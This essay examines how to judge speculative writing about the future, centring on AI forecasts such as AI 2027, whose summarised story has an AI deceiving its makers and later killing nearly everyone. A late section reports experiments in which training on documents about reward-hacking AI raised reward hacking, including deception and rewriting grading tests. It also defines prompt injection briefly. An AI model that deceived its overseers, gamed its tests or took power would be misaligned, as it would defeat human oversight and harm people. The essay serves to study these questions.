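| In 2025 AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's program Cicero reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |
| By 2026 rival regimes of censorship and propaganda have divided the internet into territories | China and Russia restrict their internet heavily, but the West has not split into separate left-wing and right-wing territories |

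This is an impressive list, particularly the specific figure for computing power. He was weakest on what people would do with the technology. He expected machines to be good at propaganda and society to reorganise itself around that, and he underestimated how many people would want help with homework and email.

Two cautions apply. First, readers picked this scenario out after it had done well. Other people were writing short fictional histories of AI at about the same time, and hardly anyone has graded them, so Cowen's condition isn't met. Second, most of the scenario's successful predictions extend things that existed in 2021, when large language models were already a year or two old and improving as they grew. Kokotajlo saw sooner than most people how far this would go, which took judgement but few concepts that his readers lacked.

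Kokotajlo came closer in a passage about what chatbots would say about their own feelings. He argued that companies would train them to give whatever answers caused the least trouble, so their answers would be poor evidence of whether they felt anything. Hardly anyone outside a few research groups had a use for that idea in 2021, but he could still explain it in ordinary words.

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he published another scenario, *AI 2027*, with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They again wrote forwards, one period at a time, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They took comments from more than 100 readers and ran about 25 role-playing exercises in which people played companies, governments and AI systems. They also published separate studies of computing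 power, timing, security and the goals AI systems might have.

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain:

- In 2025 AI agents are clumsy but useful, and OpenBrain builds the largest data centres ever seen.
- During 2026 its systems speed up its own research, and China gathers its AI work into one national effort.
- In early 2027 Chinese spies steal a leading model, and OpenBrain's next one writes software better than any human being.
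- By September 2027 an AI does AI research better than people do. Its makers find signs that it is deceiving them.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on to stay ahead of China, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, rebuilds its systems so that people can follow their reasoning, and keeps control of them, although a very small group then holds that control.

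AI 2027 describes a plausible course of events with roughly the most likely date, as its website stated. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, a mistake that a title with a year in it invites. The most likely year can be a poor guide to when something will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a probability of 15 per cent, 2028 14, 2029 12 and 2030 10, and spreads the remaining 49 per cent thinly over later years. 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 85 per cent chance that the event will not happen then, and it is about as likely to happen after 2030 as by the end of 2030.

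The most detailed technical criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes under the name titotal. It concerned the study of timing, which relied on AI systems' time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a system can finish in half of its attempts. In one version of the study's model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

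On a curve like this, the starting point has little effect on the forecast date. If the target is tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours, a system that starts at one-hour tasks gets there in about 24 months, and one that starts at one-second tasks in about 39. A 3,600-fold difference in present ability moves the date by only 15 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the same difference would move it by 53 months. In that version of the model, the conclusion came mostly from the assumed shape of the curve, and titotal argued that past data gave little support for that shape.

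Lifland accepted several corrections. He and his colleagues defended the general idea that later doublings should be easier, since someone who can complete a five-year project needs little extra skill to complete a ten-year one. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the doublings speed up by 10 per cent rather than 2, or that they have started to speed up. In December 2025 the group published a new model, which put the automation of coding about three years later than the old one had.

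Another objection is that the decisive step does not follow even if the technology arrives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventions change the world only as fast as people adopt them. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect rules and caution to keep adoption slow, perhaps for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* offers Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, as a counterexample. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted obscene threats for hours. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

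The example shows that companies and the public can be much less careful than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. It doesn't refute them, because asking Grok to check a fact on a social network is not the kind of dangerous task for which they predicted delay. But the reply is stronger than its example, because the scenario depends on fast adoption mainly inside AI companies, where no regulator has to approve a new way of writing code.

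Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered the kind of criticism a scenario is meant to attract. He accepted the story's pace for the sake of argument and examined the ending in which everyone dies. By then, medicine and manufacturing in the story have advanced astonishingly. Buterin asked why the same abilities had not also produced air filters, early detection of new germs and rapid vaccines, which would make a biological attack far less deadly. The scenario advances the means of attack but leaves defence roughly where it is today, a mistake Yudkowsky had warned against in 1998.

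The story does contain an answer of sorts, since by 2030 people have turned over most of their industry and defences to the AI that attacks them, so better defences give it more control. This makes the ending plausible, but only if people have handed over nearly everything to systems that share one hidden aim. A reader who thinks some countries would refuse can dispute that specific step, which an abstract claim that AI might be dangerous would not have exposed.

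### How *AI 2027* has fared so far

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 themselves. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but found that quantitative measures, such as test scores and company revenue, had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described. In July 2026 they added a note that the figure now looked "more like 75%".

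At a pace of 65 per cent, twelve months of progress in the scenario took about eighteen months in reality. At 75 per cent, it would take sixteen. The scenario has an AI coding better than any person in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If the slower pace held throughout, that would happen in about March 2028, and at the faster pace it would happen in the last months of 2027. These dates are rough because the AI systems in the scenario speed up research. A late start would delay that help too, and nobody has measured how large it will be.

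Part of the shortfall came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The scenario expected AI agents to score 85 per cent on it by the middle of 2025, but the best scores published by that August were about 75 per cent.

The forecasters graded their own scenario, so they chose which measures to include and what counted as on schedule, though they did publish a result that counted against the scenario's title. The larger limitation is that the grades cover only 2025, the scenario's most ordinary year. Nearly everything alarming in it, including the theft, the deception and the race, comes later, and accuracy about the first few steps is weak evidence for the last ones.

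Other forecasters have underestimated progress in AI. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, AI specialists put the chance that a machine would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on shorter-term questions, put it at 2.3 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level results in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert on the standing panel it now surveys was probably still underestimating progress substantially.

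Kurzweil expected too much too soon, *AI 2027* has so far predicted advances somewhat too early, and a large panel of careful people has predicted them too late. This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that speculation about technology always gets ahead of events. But the institute's evidence concerns test scores, and the panel may still be right about how much the abilities those tests measure will change ordinary life.

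### Counting the concepts that forecasters missed

All these grades come from checking a sentence written beforehand against what happened. In Tetlock's study the researchers even wrote the sentences, and the forecasters only supplied numbers. A forecaster in 1988 therefore could not lose points for failing to think of something that did not yet have a name.

These studies measure hit rates, the share of predictions that came true. This is like precision in search, the share of results that are relevant. Librarians and search engineers also measure recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found. Someone who makes three safe predictions about 2050 may get them all right and still miss almost everything that matters that year. To learn how conceptual novelty affects forecasts, researchers would also need to measure recall. They could start by listing what mattered at the later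 date, then check how much of it the earlier forecasts described.

Suppose that historians who have not read Clarke's 1986 book list the 40 concepts they would most need in order to explain daily life in 2019 to a visitor. Other people then search the book for each concept and put it into one of four groups:

- Clarke used the concept.
- He described it by its function, as Wells did with his atomic bombs.
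- He missed it, although people in 1986 already had the concept.
- He missed it, and nobody had it yet.

Suppose the counts are 10, 6, 14 and 10. Clarke would have reached 16 of the 40, or 40 per cent, whatever his hit rate was. He would have missed the 14 in the third group because his list was too short, and talking to the right person could have lengthened it. Only the last 10 would be failures that no amount of care could have prevented. If researchers did this for many books, they could see whether that last group grows steadily as forecasts look further ahead or jumps at certain times, which is close to what Hanson and Vinge disagreed about.

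Telling the last two groups apart would take some work, because a concept can be older than its name. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in a document so that a chatbot follows them, got its name in 2022. A writer in 2021 could have explained it in a sentence, so a scenario that left it out belongs in the third group.

Hindsight would make graders too generous to the second group. To check this, researchers could mix Clarke's sentences with vague ones from unrelated books of the same age and hide who wrote each sentence. If graders credited the unrelated sentences with predicting smartphones nearly as often as Clarke's, his would deserve little credit.

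The list is the weakest part. One historian may enter "social media" as a single concept and another may enter six. Two groups could make their lists separately, which would also help estimate how many concepts both had missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one group lists 40 concepts and the other 30, with 20 in common, the same calculation gives 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60 in all. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 would be missing from both. The true number would probably be higher, because historians who live at the same time overlook many of the same things. People often name a change only after they have lived with it for some years, so a list of the concepts needed to explain 2026 will very likely be longer if it is made in 2050 than if it is made now.

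## Standards for speculative writing

Clarke's remark about robots and higher values passed its grading because nobody could say what would have made it false. He could have specified this when he wrote it. Clarke and others who speculate about the future have set rules for doing it well.

### Rules that writers have set themselves

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over two billion years. In the preface he recommended "controlled imagination", which stays within the bounds set by the writer's culture, because he thought the merely fantastic had little power. He had pestered scientists at Liverpool for help with the facts. He also told readers that the book was a myth and not a prophecy. He had written humanity's self-destruction into the story for aesthetic reasons, and he hoped the League of Nations would prevent anything of the kind.

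A reader of Stapledon's preface knows not to treat the disaster as a forecast. But Stapledon saw a difficulty in his rule that writers should keep to what present culture can supply. He was almost certain that much of the future would seem incredible to his contemporaries, so a story with nothing fantastic in it would be implausible. A writer who follows the rule will also leave out any idea that present culture lacks.

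In *Hazards of Prophecy*, a chapter of *Profiles of the Future*, Arthur C. Clarke (1962) distinguished two ways that predictions fail. In a failure of nerve, people know the relevant facts but refuse to accept what they imply. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to prove that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. A failure of imagination occurs when people reason well from what they know but don't allow for a crucial fact that nobody has discovered yet. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that we could never learn what the stars are made of, but within decades astronomers were finding out by splitting starlight with a spectroscope.

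Comte's mistake was to say that we could "never" learn the chemistry of a star. Clarke did not blame him for failing to imagine the spectroscope. Comte would have been right if he had written that no method known in 1835 could reveal a star's chemistry.

Clarke also showed that a simple, accurate description can still convince nobody. If a scientist in 1890 were told that two lumps of a certain metal do nothing when held apart, but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal when suddenly brought together, he would understand every word and call it magic. Clarke's further claim that no scientist could ever have predicted such a device is too strong, because Szilard thought of a chain reaction before one existed.

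On his website, The Technium, Kevin Kelly drew a dilemma from Clarke: "Any believable prediction will be wrong. Any correct prediction will be unbelievable." This is a fair warning against judging speculation by how plausible it sounds, but it is an exaggeration. Asimov's prediction of telephone screens was believable in 1964, and it came true.

Two scholars of organisations, Gümüşay and Reinecke, include plausibility among their proposed criteria for speculative research. In *Imagining Desirable Futures* (2024), they want researchers to theorise about futures worth having, and their earlier essay *Researching for desirable futures* states that the aim is not to predict a probable future. They still want others to be able to evaluate the work, so they ask for "speculative rigour". *Webinar* (2024), an announcement of a talk by Reinecke, lists the criteria for speculative rigour as generative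 potency, process transparency, plausible desirability and speculative plausibility.

Process transparency is probably the easiest standard to apply, because a writer can show the steps that led from an assumption to a picture of the future. Plausibility is the hardest, because a scientist in 1890 would have used it to reject the atomic bomb. It works better for judging the steps than the result.

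Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), described what AI might do for health, poverty, government and work in the five to ten years after it surpasses Nobel prizewinners in most fields. He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he benefits if people have high hopes for AI. He said he usually avoided the subject because companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists and their leaders like prophets. He also wanted to avoid a "sci-fi" tone, which he thought brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. He offered educated guesses meant to capture the flavour of events even if most of the details were wrong.

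Admitting a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, but it tells readers where to be suspicious. His rule about tone is more doubtful. Part of his reason was that uploaded minds and space travel put most people off, though he acknowledged that this has no bearing on whether they will happen. A writer who drops whatever sounds like science fiction will be easier to believe but, if Kelly is even partly right, more likely to miss the largest changes.

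### Six standards and their costs

These rules and the failures behind them suggest that writers should say which task the piece attempts, keep conditional claims conditional, name the constraint behind each claim, offer rival accounts, say what would count against their own, and note where existing concepts no longer apply.

Readers need to know whether a writer is trying to predict a future, describe it, refer to it or convey what a life in it would be like, because success means something different for each aim. Drechsel similarly proposes in *Applied Critical Futures Studies* that people who study the future should recognise which epistemological stance they are working from. *AI 2027* would have served readers better with a plainer label of its aim. The label has to stay the same afterwards, because otherwise a writer can call a piece "only a scenario" when it fails and a prediction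 when it succeeds.

Conditional claims need the same care, since Nordmann's "if" easily turns into a "then". Suppose a writer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that people will learn to halt ageing, and a 60 per cent chance that pensions would collapse if they did. The chance that pensions will collapse for this reason is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent, but a reader who forgets the condition will remember 60. Amodei handled this fairly well by saying he would assume that powerful AI arrives and that everything goes right. Repeating the condition in every sentence makes dull prose, and stating it at the start and again wherever the writer asks somebody to act is usually enough.

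When a writer names the constraint behind each claim, readers can see which claims depend on the same constraint and would fail together. Amodei thought AI could speed up the great discoveries of biology tenfold or more, partly because a few people make a large share of them, which suggests skill more than luck. He also argued that many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. Because he gave these reasons, a critic can answer that the same few people may also have the best laboratories, and that a discovery can look overdue only because we now know it was there. The drawback is that constraints are easier to identify for subjects like wages and the speed of signals than for friendship, so a writer who keeps strictly to this rule will have very little to say about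 friendship.

Presenting rival accounts helps keep a single detailed story from seeming inevitable. The accounts are most useful when they differ in an assumption. If they are only cheerful, grim and in-between versions of the same story, readers tend to pick the middle one. Vinge's practice was better, because he compared scenarios to find early signs that would distinguish them. But a second account takes nearly as long to write as the first, and however many a writer supplies, there is still some probability that none of them is right.

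A writer should also say what would show the account to be wrong. Amodei's promise to capture the flavour of events is hard to test, since people who disagree about whether he was right will probably disagree about what the flavour was. His remark that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer is also hard to test, because it fits almost any date. His definition of powerful AI is much better because it lists abilities that people can check, such as carrying out tasks that take weeks and directing experiments. A reader can therefore tell roughly when his five to ten years would begin.

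No reader will live to check a claim about the year 3000, but some of its premises may be testable now. *Speculating for Epiplexity* (2026) describes a proposal by Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon for a "science fiction science", in which researchers run controlled experiments on speculative futures. Such experiments could show how people react to an imitation of a future device, but not how people who had grown up with the real one would react. A writer who wants to make testable claims may also be tempted to predict only what is easy to measure.

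A writer marking where concepts run out has to say which question has no answer and why, not just that the future will be wonderful beyond imagination. Amodei did this when he discussed how people would earn a living once AI was better and cheaper at nearly everything. He listed some possibilities, including a basic income, but suspected that the answer would be stranger and that nobody had yet envisioned it well. Wells did the opposite when he used the invented word "inducive", which can make a gap look like an explanation. However, admitting the gap spoils the illusion of having visited the future. It can also become a habit, like the remark Sandberg complained about because it ended conversations about the singularity.

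### A paragraph rewritten

Here is a loose paragraph about life after people learn to share memories:

> By 2070 we will share memories as easily as photographs. Nobody will lie, because anyone will be able to see what happened. Courts will close, and couples will never misunderstand each other. Children will skip school and remember being physicists. We cannot imagine how beautiful this closeness will be, but everyone who has it will agree that life before was hardly life.

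The same paragraph might read like this after revision:

> In this scenario, people can record a memory and replay it in someone else's mind as vividly as one of that person's own. I give that less than one chance in twenty by 2070, and everything below depends on it. Courts would stay open, because memories are often wrong and a perfect copy would include the mistakes. Employers and jealous spouses would start asking for recordings, because a refusal would look like guilt. If buyers would pay more for a false memory than it costs to forge one, people would also sell forgeries. If sharing works only between people who have practised together for years, it would be about as common as playing in a string quartet, and hardly any of this would happen. I would give up the point about courts if witnesses who exchanged recordings nearly always came to agree on the facts and turned out to be right.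 People who remember forty other childhoods may not divide memories into "mine" and "yours" as we do, and I don't know what distinction they would draw instead.

The revised version is more than twice as long and much less exciting, but it corrects a mistake. The loose paragraph treats seeing what somebody remembers as seeing what happened, and the author had to notice the difference when looking for a reason why courts would close. Looking for incentives then led the author to the employers and the forgers, which are better ideas than the ones they replaced.

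A reader who thinks the law would forbid employers to ask for recordings can now say so without rejecting the whole picture. Researchers could test part of the claim about courts today by having witnesses to a staged theft wear small cameras, watch each other's films and then describe what happened. If the witnesses still disagreed, exchanging memories would be unlikely to settle the matter either, since memory is less reliable than film.

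The revised paragraph omits the children who remember being physicists, the most original idea in the loose paragraph, because no known constraint determines whether a remembered skill would work in a head that had never practised it. Another author might have kept them and noted that this was a guess about something nobody understands. It also leaves out the promise that everyone who shares memories will approve of it. Paul's vampires approve of being vampires too, so such approval would not show that the change was good.

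### Accounts that change what they describe

People who read about a future may act differently because of it, as capitalists could after reading Marx. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. A self-defeating prediction helps prevent what it predicts. In 1933 *The Times* reported that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed talk of power from atoms as moonshine. The report annoyed Leo Szilard, another physicist, who thought of the chain reaction soon afterwards.

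Accurate forecasting is sometimes possible despite such effects. Suppose that the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge is 90 per cent if nobody forecasts one, and falls by 0.8 points for every point of probability in the forecast, because drivers stay away. A forecast of 90 per cent would lower the chance to 18 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent would lower it by 40 points, to exactly 50, and so would be accurate. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever people's response has no sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

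A forecast is harder to judge when publishing it can change the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the published probability of failure is below 30 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance otherwise, because depositors panic at 30 per cent. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 90 per cent would both be accurate, but publishing either one helps to make it accurate, so a forecaster cannot justify publishing 90 per cent merely because it was right.

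In both examples the forecaster knows how the public will respond, but nobody knows that about a transformed future. Conditional claims help a little. "If nobody stays away, there will probably be a jam" remains true even after drivers read it and stay away. A warning that people heed should therefore not count as a failed forecast, but its author still has to show that the danger was real, since anyone can claim to have prevented a disaster.

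Some writers want to influence the future they describe. Amodei hoped that an inspiring picture would rally people, and *Researching for desirable futures* describes academics as co-creating social change when they theorise about alternatives that already exist at the margins of society. These writers should be especially clear about which claims are predictions, because readers who think a future is coming anyway may see no need to work for it.

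### Whether stories about bad machines make bad machines

Writing about AI can also affect its subject through training data. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict an enormous body of text, including stories and essays about how AI systems behave. In post-training, developers teach the model to act as an assistant. If training on many accounts of scheming AIs leads a model to predict that an AI will scheme, it might scheme when someone tells it that it is an AI.

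Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a version of this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They took pretrained models and trained them further on invented documents. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described a Claude that never did it. Neither set contained an example of the behaviour. They then gave the models tasks with some temptation to cheat.

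Training the largest model on documents about a cheating Claude raised its rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, and training it on the opposite documents lowered the rate to 3.5 per cent. One of the other models showed no increase, and the researchers did not know why. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst behaviour, such as deception and rewriting the tests that graded the model's code, though some weak effects remained. In another experiment, ordinary assistant training seemed to have suppressed the effect, but when the researchers then rewarded cheating, the models trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned much more about how to get rewards. Hu and colleagues asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, and their experiments used far more text on one subject than a model would normally encounter in training.

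In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The models differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. The first was trained on ordinary text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text with about 1 per cent invented documents added, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

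The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one. They drew the situations from writing about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the situations, and the researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows the share of harmful choices before post-training.

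| What the model read about AI | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, including in situations they did not cover. The evidence about bad examples is much weaker. They added six points where the documents matched the questions and nothing elsewhere. A model choosing at random would also pick the harmful action half the time, so 51 per cent may reflect confusion as much as a tendency toward harm. The filter removed general discussion of AI along with the villains, so the lower scores in that row can't be attributed to removing the villains alone.

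After post-training, and with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time on the covered situations, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. But the model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggested that models may need exposure to bad behaviour before they can be trained to avoid it. They had the resources for only one training run per model, tested only choices between two options, and left out some kinds of post-training that leading companies now use.

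*Social Priors* (2026) reports that documents describing the people who use AI change how readily models trust and cooperate, and that documents about misaligned AI have a different effect.

After the Anthropic experiment, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, argued that publishing accounts of how AI might go wrong could make them more likely to come true. The experiments give this only modest support. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of bad examples, roughly as much text as forty thousand books, and got a better-behaved model after post-training. One more scenario will hardly be noticeable in that much text. Keeping it private also prevents critics like Buterin from finding any weak step in it.

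The most helpful training documents often discussed the danger openly, showing an AI that considered the harmful action and rejected it. A scenario writer who changes an ending so that fictional machines set a good example for real ones no longer tells readers what seems likely. Developers can address the problem themselves by adding as many good examples as they like to their training text, so no one else has to distort a forecast.

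### How far each kind of claim can go

A writer can take some claims much further than others, and the shared memories show how.

| Kind of claim | Example | How far it can go |
|---|---|---|
| What physical law rules out | A memory sent from Mars takes at least three minutes to arrive | Any date, as long as the law is right |
| What incentives favour | Employers ask applicants for recordings | As long as people still compete for jobs and the law allows it |
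| A dated probability | Less than one chance in twenty by 2070 | A few decades, with good evidence only for questions like those in Tetlock's study |
| A detail in a story | A woman replays her grandfather's wedding every spring | Any date as an illustration, but it is not evidence |
| What it would be like | Like a friend's story heard so often that it feels like one's own | As far as readers have had some similar experience |
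| A concept nobody has yet | Whatever replaces "mine" and "yours" | The writer can refer to it by its function and then has to stop |

A writer who kept to the safest rows would produce little that anyone wanted to read, and perhaps little that was useful. Speculative designers make objects from imagined futures to start people thinking, and *Speculating for Epiplexity* counts openness and ambiguity among the qualities that make speculative design fruitful. Clarke admired the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who wrote of flying machines and of carriages that moved without animals, and he called the passage more an act of faith than of logic. Bacon could not have named a constraint or offered a test. An honest search for constraints would also have ruled out Wells's Carolinum, yet his novel proved useful to Szilard.

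One answer is that the standards apply only to what a writer asks readers to believe. Stapledon met most of them in the short preface to *Last and First Men*, then was free to invent eighteen human species in the story itself. Readers can tell which task a book attempts when it is plainly a novel, so Wells did not need to give probabilities for the events in his novels.

That protects novelists more than it protects people who write essays and reports. Someone who expects to have to justify every sentence will stop having certain ideas, or stop writing them down. Suppose an author has a hundred wild ideas, four of them valuable, and the standards remove half of the valuable ones and nine-tenths of the rest. About twelve ideas survive, two of them valuable. The share of valuable ideas rises from one in twenty-five to one in six, but readers lose two valuable ideas. If one of those was as useful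 as Wells's bomb was to Szilard, the loss outweighs the gain.

Writers can reduce the loss by inventing first and applying the standards later, as happened with the revised paragraph. They can also print what they cut. A page at the back headed "Guesses I could not support" could have included the children who remember being physicists, and a reader who knows more about how skills work might find a reason to support that guess.
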